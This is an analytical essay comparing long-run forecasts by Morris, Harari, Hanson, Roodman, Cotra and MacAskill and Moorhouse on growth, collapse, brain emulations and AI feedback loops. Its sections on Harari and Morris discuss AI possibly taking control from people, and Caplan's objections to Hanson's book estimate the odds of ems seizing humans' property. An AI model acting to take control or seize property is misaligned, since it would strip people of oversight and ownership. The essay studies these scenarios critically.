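Morris has another argument for expecting a strange future, and it does not depend on his index. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that growth of 3.5 per cent a year would make the world economy more than 30 times larger in a century. Morris replied that an ice age forager could easily grasp "30 times bigger", but not what such growth would require.

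Wild plants and animals could never support an economy that large. The forager's descendants would have to become farmers, and farming changed people's health, their work and who held power. Almost everything the forager valued would disappear. Morris thinks a 30-fold increase would transform our world as thoroughly, because we do not have enough of the resources we now use to do 30 times as much of the same things.

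This argument is about what people can foresee, and Madden's novel supports it. Morris similarly says that most writers of earlier centuries who described the future could not imagine even the questions they would have needed to ask.

The size of an economy is a poor guide to how unfamiliar life becomes. World output grew nearly 20-fold during the twentieth century. Daily life changed greatly, but in 2000 people in Britain still worked for wages, sent their children to school and elected a parliament, as they had in 1900. The foragers' way of life disappeared because a larger economy required a different source of food. Whether another 30-fold increase would be as disruptive depends on what produces it.

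### The risk of collapse

Growth could also reverse. The Western score fell by a third between 100 CE and 700 CE, as the Roman Empire broke up, and did not regain its earlier level until the eighteenth century. Morris told his Carnegie Council audience that five forces were present in every great collapse he had studied: mass migration, epidemics, state failure, famine and climate change. Migration overwhelmed governments and spread disease, and the breakdown of long-distance trade brought famine.

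He thinks a modern collapse could be worse because states now have nuclear weapons and because it would affect everyone. When foragers at the end of the ice age outgrew their food supply, most groups failed to find a solution, but the few that took up farming grew and spread. He argues that the world is now so closely connected that humanity is conducting a single experiment, and nobody would be left outside it to try something else.

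Morris is nonetheless optimistic that people will solve these problems. He does not expect life to stay roughly the same with better gadgets, as in *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon about a suburban family with a flying car. He told 80,000 Hours that such a future was "staggeringly unlikely", and that if humanity avoids extinction in the near term, it will become something utterly different.

His evidence doesn't justify that confidence. Limits on fuel and climate damage make it hard to go on exactly as before, but they could lead to slower growth or cleaner energy without changing what people are. Gordon's figures show that a rich country can change fairly slowly for decades without collapsing.

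### What other historians think

According to The Chronicle Review (2013), Morris gave a talk on humanity's future at CIA headquarters in 2011, and bankers have also sought him out. But Morris said in 2013 that many of his fellow historians "absolutely hate" his numerical approach. They object that the things he counts change from one period to another. The Roman and British empires, for example, may be too different to count as two cases of the same thing.

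The same problem affects his projection. At his projected score, the largest cities would have 140 million people. An audience member suggested that information technology might instead let people live further apart, so that a huge city became a sign of poor organisation. Morris agreed that this could happen, and that his index might look like "a great joke" in 20 or 30 years.

In the later interview, he described a wider objection to forecasting. Since the nineteenth century, professional historians have prided themselves on going back to original documents, and there are no documents from the future. They also have a bad record as advisers; some, for example, encouraged the invasion of Iraq. The kindest response he has had from historians is that his work interests the public but is not really serious.

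Morris accepts much of this, but thinks historians should look for ways to test projections instead of refusing to make them. He defends his use of long trends with a story about a turkey that concludes the farmyard is safe because the farmer feeds it every morning. On Thanksgiving, the farmer cuts off its head. Morris concludes that people should not assume the future will resemble the present. But the turkey's mistake was to trust a long and regular record, and anyone who extrapolates a trend can make the same mistake. The turkey needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, so the causes behind Morris's trends matter more than their length.

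### Energy and moral values

Morris considers energy the most important cause. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), he argues that prosperity ultimately depends on energy under every definition, even one based on spiritual wellbeing. In his book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that people's moral values follow from how their society obtains energy.

Foragers move often and own little, so they have little use for a ruling class, and most forager societies are fairly equal. Farming societies needed irrigation, roads and ports, and those with a strong hierarchy were generally best at organising this work. Their members came to see obedience to kings, husbands and masters as natural. Industrial societies grew richest when they let more people trade, learn and vote, and in time slavery and male-only voting lost respectable support. Ranalli (2016) summarises the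 theory in *Fueling Value Change*: people tolerate violence less as energy capture rises, while their tolerance of hierarchy tends to increase with farming and decrease with fossil fuels.

The mechanism resembles natural selection. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that energy affects what people gain or lose by their choices, but does not determine what kind of society they have. A farming society could try to do without rulers, but a better-organised neighbour might conquer it. Giving more people the vote benefited nineteenth-century Britain, whether or not anyone understood the process.

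Morris admits that he has stronger evidence for the correlation than for the cause, and there are exceptions. About 32,000 years ago at Sungir, northeast of Moscow, foragers buried some of their dead in clothes covered with thousands of beads, alongside long rods of straightened mammoth tusk. If the graves dated from 2000 BCE, he says, archaeologists would take them for those of a powerful chief and his family. The Yir Yoront were also foragers, yet their older men controlled the axes that women needed. The Soviet Union burned huge amounts of fossil fuel but was a dictatorship. Its eventual collapse may fit Morris's theory, but China has grown rich without competitive elections.

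The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) objected on different grounds in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply printed in Morris's book. She distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold, and argued that explaining why farmers accepted slavery does not establish whether slavery was ever right. She added that people who hold a value believe it is correct, and might no longer feel bound by it if they came to think of it as merely a useful way to organise a harvest. Morris replied that he recognises no moral values beyond those that people in real societies hold.

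If Morris is right about the past, a new source of wealth could lead our descendants to hold values we would find repellent, and they might be as sure of those values as the slaveholders were of theirs. If voting and equality spread partly because industrial economies needed most people's willing effort, AI could remove that support by making the effort unnecessary. Morris could call the resulting values well suited to their time, but calling them a mistake requires a standard like Korsgaard's.

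### Harari's Neanderthal comparison

In *Sapiens*, published in English in 2014, Harari wrote that the future masters of the world will probably differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals. He had in mind genetically altered people, people joined to machines, and inorganic beings.

Neanderthals were close relatives of ours who died out about 40,000 years ago. They made tools and used fire, and they had children with our ancestors, so most people outside Africa carry a little of their DNA. In biological terms, any AI system already differs from us more than a Neanderthal did, because it has no body, childhood or ancestors. The important part of Harari's claim is that such beings would be in charge.

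The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports Harari's explanation, in a conversation in London, of how this could happen. He said that the printing press and the atom bomb were tools that people decided how to use, whereas an AI system is an agent because it can make decisions itself. He also said there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens do not control humans, and he expects the gap in intelligence between humans and AI to be at least as large as the one between chickens and humans.

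The analogy is weaker than it looks. Rulers have often controlled advisers cleverer than themselves, though the differences in intelligence were small. Chickens also had no part in creating humans or choosing what humans want, whereas engineers build AI systems and try to shape their aims. Nobody yet knows how well this would work with a system far more intelligent than its makers. Harari's examples are a reason for caution, but they do not establish a rule for machines.

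### Can people keep control?

*The Economist* asked Harari for his view of Elon Musk's forecast, made earlier to the magazine, that within ten years AI would far surpass human intelligence and create extreme abundance, and that people would probably not control it. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, Harari said that on current trends AI was quite likely to overtake us and take control within ten years. But he rejected the idea that this was inevitable, and said that AI companies reduce their own responsibility by claiming it is.

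*赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (数智奔流, 2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, lists among Harari's main points that people may hand over important decisions themselves, for efficiency, competition or convenience, without any machine having to rebel. In finance, for instance, AI could end up making the decisions because the system had grown too complex for any person to follow.

His warning about chickens is consistent with his hope that people can stay in control, because he opposes the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. He told the London audience that people should use existing systems in fields such as medicine and transport. On this view, people can keep control if they decide in time not to build AI they could not control.

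Morris doubts that they can. He told 80,000 Hours that AI was becoming "an unstoppable force", and compared preventing it to stopping a more intelligent species from replacing its rivals. He said Neanderthals probably could not even conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals did not create *Homo sapiens*, whereas people decide whether to build each new AI system. Morris also notes that the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by about 90 per cent since the 1980s, so rival states can sometimes limit a dangerous technology. AI may be harder to limit, because it is useful in ordinary life and computers are easier to hide than missiles. Harari is right that the outcome depends on decisions people have yet to make, but they may not make them.

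### Larger societies or different beings

Morris starts from scale and Harari starts from what kind of being makes decisions, but their forecasts overlap. Morris also thinks "the boundaries of humanity as we know it" will probably disappear within a century. In 2010 he suggested that computers might link human brains together. By 2023 he thought machine intelligence would probably develop separately and might have little interest in merging with us. He said our understanding of its intentions would probably be as limited as his horses' understanding of him and his wife.

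They differ more in what evidence would support their forecasts. Morris's projection would come true if energy use, cities, weapons and information technology grew enough. His score could reach 5,000 even if AI ran the power stations, armies and computer networks and people had no say. Harari would regard this as the end of human control, even if people lived in comfort and their daily routines had hardly changed.

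Harari's forecast could also come true without much growth. Governments and banks could gradually hand their main decisions to AI over the next ten years while the largest cities stayed the same size and people used no more energy than they do now. Something other than people would then be shaping history for the first time, but Morris's index would barely change.

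## Robin Hanson's eras of economic growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the rate of growth has itself jumped at least twice and could jump again within about a century, whereas Morris extended twentieth-century growth into the twenty-first. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that today's economy would amaze a Roman merchant as much as Rome's would have amazed a caveman. He expected our grandchildren's economy to amaze us in the same way.

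### Three eras and two jumps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years. Nearly all of that time has no records of output, but most people lived close to subsistence until a few centuries ago, so population is a rough guide to output. Hanson took most of his 54 data points from the economist Brad De Long, whose series includes the value of new kinds of goods and so shows faster modern growth than the usual statistics.

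Hanson found that a few long eras of steady growth fit the data well. He calls each one a growth mode. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually outgrows the rest.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speedup over the era before | Doublings so far (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 225,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 910 years | 247-fold | 7 |
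| Industry | about 15 years | 61-fold | 10 |

To describe how one mode gives way to another, he combined the output of the old mode, x, with that of the new one, y:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the total is the sum of the two. A larger a makes the change more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land, and 0.094 for industry, which both helped farmers and drew workers away from them.

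Hanson preferred this version to a simple sum, but it has matched later growth poorly. It implies that the change to industry is still under way and that the economy will eventually double every 6.3 years. By 2020, halfway through the change, the doubling time should have been about 12.5 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) finds that world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. De Long's more generous way of counting would narrow this gap but probably not close it. The 15-year figure, which Hanson uses in his later work, is closer to what has happened.

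### The next doubling time

If a third jump were as large as one of the first two, the new doubling time would be

15 years ÷ 247 ≈ 22 days, or 15 years ÷ 61 ≈ 90 days.

An economy that doubles every 90 days grows about 16-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 22 days grows about 90,000-fold. At the slower rate, the economy would double as many times in two and a half years as it had in the industrial era up to 2008.

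This forecast rests on two past speedups, too few to tell how much speedups vary. Even if the next one came from the same distribution, it would have only a one in three chance of falling between the first two in size, because each of the three would be equally likely to be the middle one. Two speedups also don't establish that there will be a third. Hanson adds an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, about 150 times slower than the forager economy grew. But brain size doesn't measure economic output, and he says the evidence becomes more speculative the further back he looks.

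A forecaster in 1700 would have known of only one earlier jump in the growth rate, from hunting to farming, which cut the doubling time by a factor of 247. Using the same method, they would have divided the farming era's doubling time of 910 years by 247 and predicted a doubling time of 3.7 years for the next era. The actual doubling time was about 15 years, four times as long as predicted, but someone who expected farming-era growth to continue would have been wrong by a factor of 61.

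The date of the next jump is even less certain than the speed. The forager economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven, so by 2008, after ten doublings, the industrial era already seemed overdue to end. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the next jump will come around 2075.

Hanson's estimates have also changed. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years when he announced his first results in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In his most recent restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he puts the transition within the next few centuries.

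| Hanson's estimate | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| First announcement, 1998 | 1 month to 4 years |
| Paper, simple sum of eras | 18 days to 4 years |
| Paper, preferred version | 9 to 16 days |
| IEEE Spectrum article, 2008 | 1 week to 1 month |
| *The Age of Em*, 2016 | 1 month |
| Recent restatement | a few months or less |

The 2008 article's range for the next era's doubling time is shorter than its own figures imply. A 60- to 250-fold speedup from the current doubling time of 15 years would give three weeks to three months.

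### One accelerating curve

Other economists see a single acceleration where Hanson sees jumps. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed that more people have more ideas, and that better ideas allow the world to feed more people. Growth would then speed up continuously as the world economy got larger. Roodman uses a general form of this idea:

growth rate = s × (output)ᴮ

The economy grows at a steady rate if B is zero, and each doubling takes less time than the last if B is above zero. Kremer put B at about 1 for population. In the online discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman puts it at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BCE. With that value, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next three would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 years.

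Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity sooner than that, with a median date of 2047, because recent growth has been slower than the curve predicts. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same year. Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated boom ended in a crash.

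Such curves have made wrong predictions before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and projected, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The acceleration probably stopped because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that growth can keep speeding up if extra output leads to extra people, who then find new ideas. Without that link, we would not expect growth to have risen since 1880, and it hasn't. Machines that could do people's work would restore the link, because a richer economy could build more of them.

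Roodman's test gives some support to the idea that growth comes in jumps. He fitted his curve to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. Output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low since 1990. A smooth curve with random disturbances should not miss in the same direction several times in a row. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes.

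### Unreliable ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found most of the ancient figures behind these models extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted the accelerating curve to data from before 1700, B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with steady growth. Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mainly arguing against a B of 1, even though any value above zero eventually leads to an explosion.

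In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed how much can depend on the estimate of world population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if there were more people in the year 1 than historians think, and population only doubled by 1700, that slower rate would have multiplied it about 60-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is quite plausible and requires no acceleration.

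Hanson's figure for foraging is no more certain. It depends almost entirely on estimates that there were 10,000 early humans two million years ago and 4 million people at the end of the ice age. If there were 100,000 early humans instead, the forager economy would have doubled every 375,000 years, and the predicted doubling time for the next era would fall from 22 days to 13.

Christiano leans towards the single curve. He points out that a model with a series of eras has more adjustable numbers, so it is easier to fit to any data, yet it still fits the centuries after 1500 badly. Garfinkel finds jumps at least as plausible, because foragers, farmers and industrial workers produced things in such different ways. Nomadic foragers, for example, could not accumulate buildings and heavy tools.

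Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but the ancient data cannot show whether that was the latest of several jumps, part of a long acceleration or a one-off event. If it was a one-off, history gives much less reason to expect another. Anyone who forecasts a further speedup therefore needs to say what would cause it.

### A society of copied minds

Hanson's answer is that factories will learn to make workers. He argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can already double the stock of machines in a few weeks or months, but more machines are of little use without people to work with them. In a standard model, output Y depends on capital K, labour L and technology A:

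Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

When L grows slowly, each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines can also do the work of L, the formula becomes Y = AK, and doubling the machines doubles output. An economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output then grows at a constant rate, which could be very high.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this result requires the exponent on K to be exactly 1. If it is even slightly lower, growth eventually slows, though this could happen late. With an exponent of 0.9, the growth rate halves only after the stock of machines has grown a thousandfold.

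In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that the new workers will be copies of human minds. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model that responds as that brain would. The copy, which he calls an "em" (short for emulation), would remember the person's life and behave as the person did.

Much of the book follows from how cheaply ems can be copied. Employers would keep adding copies until wages fell to the cost of running one, which is too little for a human to live on. They would also want the best workers, so most ems would be copies of about a thousand people. An em could copy itself for a task of a few hours, and the copy would then end or retire and run at a slower speed. Most ems would work in virtual reality, in a few hot, crowded cities where pipes of cooling water would take up about as much room as the computers.

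A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than we do. A month would feel like 83 years to it, so an economy that doubled every month would seem to change more slowly than ours does to us. The whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time.

Ordinary humans would live away from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on income from their investments. Hanson compares them to today's foragers and subsistence farmers, who have little influence on the industrial world. He thinks rich industrial people have drifted back towards forager values, such as tolerance and a love of leisure. Ems would be poor and hard-working, so he expects their values to be more like those of farmers.

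### Forecasting with ordinary social science

Vinge thought that people could not forecast events beyond the arrival of a greater intelligence. Hanson wrote his book partly to refute claims that nobody can foresee the social effects of a radically new technology. He assumed one invention, computer emulations of human brains ("ems"), and worked out its consequences using widely accepted theories from economics, physics, psychology and other fields. For example, traffic congestion limits the size of today's cities, but ems could meet without travelling, so their cities could grow much larger.

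In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson says the book contains hundreds of forecasts. He wants critics to judge whether each follows from standard theory if ems exist, leaving aside how likely ems are. He put this to Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, who ranked the book's accuracy at the 20th percentile of what social science professors would achieve at the same task. Caplan argued that everything depends on which people are copied, and that no standard theory covers this. He said that if employers chose the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the details would be wrong.

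Hanson replied that low wages, fast growth and short-lived copies do not depend on the ems' personalities. He is right, because all three follow from cheap copying. Caplan's criticism is stronger against the chapters on love, religion and friendship. Hanson's method can produce a detailed and consistent account of a strange society, which is more than Vinge thought possible, but nobody can check it until such a society exists.

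### Caplan's objections

Caplan and Hanson argued about the book at length on the economics website Econlib (2016). In his first review there, Caplan objected that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction, and quotes the Roman playwright Terence: "I am human, I consider nothing human alien to me."

Hanson's claim, though, is about habits and attitudes. He says modern readers would shudder at what their farming ancestors thought about slavery, marriage and obedience. He and Caplan can both be right, because people with the same basic nature can live by very different rules. Hanson even needs human nature to be fairly constant, because otherwise today's social science would be no guide to ems. Caplan's objection therefore counts against the idea that ems would be hard to understand, but their world could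 still be very different from ours.

Caplan also thought it odd to call humans marginal when they would own most of the wealth. He compared them to shareholders, who are not marginal just because they don't assemble the cars. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that six of the ten objections were mainly about his language. Caplan then doubted that humans would keep their property. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, the risk in a single calendar year would be about 40 per cent, which assumes about 100 generations a year. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would go through about 40 generations of 25 years each in a calendar year, making the risk about 18 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

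Hanson and Caplan's main economic dispute was over whether the economy could double every month. Hanson relied on the historical pattern and on 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took one to ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in one to five weeks. Caplan answered that the real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources. In a summary of his views for Econlib, he wrote that the world economy will never double even once a year.

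Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry, yet people eventually overcame the obstacles. Caplan responded that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles. He thought that even if ems existed, a one-in-a-million chance of them making the economy double every month was a generous estimate.

The bottleneck argument is strong. Suppose doubling the economy were one job that now takes 15 years. To finish it in a month, people would have to speed up nearly every part 180-fold. If 1 per cent of the job still took as long as it does now, that part alone would take 55 days. The earlier jumps also took centuries or millennia, which gave laws and customs time to change.

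But Caplan's odds are far too confident. Doubling once a year would be a 15-fold speedup, a quarter the size of the smaller of the two past jumps. He reasonably demands strong evidence for a claim as precise as a one-month doubling time, and Hanson does not have that evidence. But treating any large speedup as practically impossible is much less reasonable when at least one has already happened.

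### AI without brain emulation

In 2008 Hanson thought copying the brain offered the best chance of building human-level machine intelligence within a century. Engineers have instead trained AI systems largely on human writing, and these systems already do much intellectual work that once required a person.

Hanson's case for faster growth does not depend on ems. He wrote in the same article that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* likewise finds that growth models typically predict explosive growth if AI allows capital to replace labour very effectively. Hanson doubts that AI improving itself would be the main cause, because thousands of feedback loops exist and hardly any have changed the growth rate of the whole economy. His mechanism requires substitutes for almost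 all the workers in a factory, including manual workers, but AI has advanced further in intellectual work.

Parts of Hanson's picture of society also apply to AI that doesn't resemble people. Developers can train one AI system and run many copies of it, starting a copy for a single task and then shutting it down. If AI could do every job, competition would push wages towards the cost of running the machines.

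The parts of Hanson's analysis that depend on ems being human do not apply to AI systems trained on text, which have no childhood memories, living relatives or retirement to look forward to. Hanson's hope for ordinary humans relied partly on such ties, because ems who had human friends and shared a legal system with humans might be reluctant to rob them. Caplan expected little practical difference between ems and other AI, since he thought employers would choose docile people to copy.

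Hanson could describe ems in detail because they would be people, whom economists and psychologists have long studied. Research on how large numbers of AI systems behave together has barely begun. If such systems come to run the economy, their society may be harder to foresee than the em society in his book, even if output grows no faster than he predicted.

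## Ten thousand years of progress by 2050: Ajeya Cotra's forecast

Hanson inferred a coming jump in growth from earlier jumps and then looked for a cause, whereas Cotra starts with the cause. She forecasts that AI will take over first the intellectual work and then the physical work of making more AI. She described this sequence in an interview that Wiblin says was recorded on 20 October 2025. She has since joined METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

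### From computer work to factories

Cotra expects AI to outperform any human expert at every task that people can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. It would beat the best virologists at the parts of virology that need no laboratory, and the best programmers at programming. Weaker systems would have spread widely and changed the world by then.

Such an AI could not do physical work itself, but Cotra thinks it could use human workers to build robots. Within a year or two, she thinks, the robots could gather raw materials, repair machines and run the factories that make AI chips. She is very unsure how hard this will be, but says robotics is improving quickly for the same reasons as other AI, namely large models, more data and learning by imitation. AI and robots could then make more AI and robots without waiting for more people, and she sees no reason for economic growth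 to stay near 2 per cent a year.

The timetable leaves some room for delay, because if the robots were ready in 2035, 15 years would remain until 2050. But a forecast that needs several steps is less likely than any one of them. If expert-level AI, capable robots and very fast growth each had a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all three would be 34 per cent.

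### Three feedback loops

Cotra recommends *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Result | Main remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms and training data | Better AI on the same chips | The supply of chips |
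| Chip technology | Research on chips and the machines that make them | More computing power per chip | The number of factories |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, power stations and mines | More chips and robots | Energy, materials and space |

The software loop, a version of Good's intelligence explosion, could begin first because it needs no new factories. But such a loop can fizzle out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful plain-paper copier. It must have saved some time for the engineers who designed its successor, but this did not lead to runaway improvement in copiers.

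The outcome depends on how many times the performance of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Call this number r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of performance takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer and progress slows down. The dividing line is 1. Studies of past software research generally put r above 1, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate. Davidson's best guess, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports, is that it would squeeze three years of AI progress into one, or possibly as many as ten.

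Better chip designs would take longer to have an effect, because factories have to make the chips first. Chip production is the most physical of the loops and depends on robots. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". But a surgical robot controlled by a person can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, so some machines are already precise enough for fine work. The main obstacles are teaching robots to control themselves and making them cheaply.

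Mass production might bring down the cost of robots. Since 1976, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price fell by roughly a quarter each time capacity doubled. Robot prices could fall in a similar way, though robots have many more moving parts than solar panels.

If the software loop alone closed, the world would have extremely capable AI but much the same houses, hospitals and power stations as before. That could make the world hard to understand. For material life to change as much as it has since the hunter-gatherer era, though, machines would also have to do most of the building. Cotra's comparison therefore depends on the chip production loop closing too, and on robots spreading from chip factories to the rest of the economy.

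### The growth it would take

Cotra's comparison does not mention economic output, but output gives a rough idea of how much change it implies. Suppose the world economy has grown about 30,000-fold since everyone lived by foraging, which is nearly 15 doublings. To repeat that in the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, it would have to double about every 19 months, growing each year by

30,000^(1/24) − 1 ≈ 54 per cent.

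Much of the past growth came from having more people. If output per person has grown 64-fold, or six doublings, it would have to grow about 19 per cent a year to repeat that rise by 2050.

The two historical figures, a 64-fold rise in output per person and a 30,000-fold rise in total output, are inconsistent. In Hanson's data, the population at the end of the ice age was 4 million, and today's 8.3 billion is about 2,000 times as many. With a 64-fold rise per person, total output would have grown about 130,000-fold, which agrees with the 17 doublings Hanson counted in the farming and industrial eras. A 30,000-fold rise in total output would mean only about a 14-fold rise per person. Part of the difference comes from how much value economists assign to things that no forager could buy, such as antibiotics.

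The table shows the growth needed under each estimate. The last column assumes nothing unusual happens until 2035, when Cotra's robots might be ready, and leaves out ordinary growth before then.

| Growth since foraging | Doublings | Yearly growth needed from 2026 | Yearly growth needed from 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, 14-fold | 3.8 | 12% | 19% |
| Output per person, 64-fold | 6 | 19% | 32% |
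| Total output, 30,000-fold | 15 | 54% | 99% |
| Total output, 130,000-fold | 17 | 63% | 119% |

The per-person figures are the better guide to how individual lives would change, and nobody expects the population to grow 2,000-fold again by 2050. Even the lowest per-person figure is far above anything a rich country has sustained. But Cotra's forecast requires a smaller increase in the growth rate than Hanson's. An economy that doubled every 19 months would be growing about nine times as fast as in Hanson's industrial era, while he expected growth in the next era to be at least 60 times as fast. If the growth started late, the total economy would have to double about once a year, which Caplan said would never happen.

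### Changes that output misses

Output is a poor measure of how strange life becomes, partly because economists calculate it by adding up what people pay for goods and services and adjusting for price changes. A reader commenting on Wiblin's summary of the interview gives the example of AI-made pictures and videos. The world has vastly more of them than ten years ago, but they cost so little that they add almost nothing to measured output. The reader expects people to spend more on status goods, which AI cannot make plentiful, and suggests tracking energy use instead of output. By Morris's figures, Western energy use per person has risen 57-fold since the ice age, close to the 64-fold estimate for output.

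Energy use is also an incomplete measure of change, because some of the greatest changes since foraging cannot happen twice. About 4 in 100 children now die before the age of five, so curing every childhood disease could save at most four more in every 100. Doubling life expectancy a second time would mean an average life of nearly 150 years. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* estimate that rapid AI progress could add ten years, about a quarter of the gain since foraging. If AI makes the world of 2050 as different as Cotra suggests, most of the difference will probably have to come from changes other than better survival.

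### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a milder acceleration than Cotra forecasts, and give a model for it. They think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems together match the research effort of all human scientists.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the speed by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the years 1925 to 1935. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and within a year 30 former colonies become independent states and write constitutions. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably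 have been quite different and much riskier.

If everything sped up tenfold, people would also think ten times faster, so nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Something similar happened to the Yir Yoront and the people of Greenland, who had to respond to new things faster than their customs could change.

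The argument that such a decade is likely uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about 32 times faster. The exponent β is 2.4, because discoveries get harder to make as technology advances. With research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, as it has for about a century, technology improves by

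0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

To make progress ten times faster, research effort would first have to rise 21.5-fold. It would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year for ten years to offset the increasing difficulty, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade requires at least 600 times as much research effort, or roughly a doubling every year.

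AI could supply far more than that. In 2025 the cost of running AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends allow about 25 times as much AI work each year as the year before. Even in their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches that of humans, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would then improve about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at today's pace. Solving their equation exactly gives about 33-fold, or 280 years, which makes little difference to the argument.

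A more serious difficulty is that thinking is only part of research. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by giving physical work and equipment a 30 per cent weight in research. If neither grew, the amount of thinking would have to start nearly four times higher and grow about 43 per cent faster to compensate, which the projected supply of AI could easily provide.

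But the adjustment assumes that extra thought can always make up for missing experiments, though less and less efficiently. In a footnote, they consider what happens if researchers run out of work to do in parallel. Ten million times as much research effort would then make progress only about 13 times faster, even before accounting for discoveries getting harder. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" on this assumption. The conclusion therefore depends less on the amount of AI thinking than on how far it can replace waiting and testing, which nobody has measured at anything like this scale.

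They reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and simulate some of what laboratories now do by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken laboratories decades to work out. They also argue that average progress could be very fast even if medicine stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This argument gives little support to Cotra's comparison, because a century of progress in mathematics would change most people's lives much less than a century of progress in every field.

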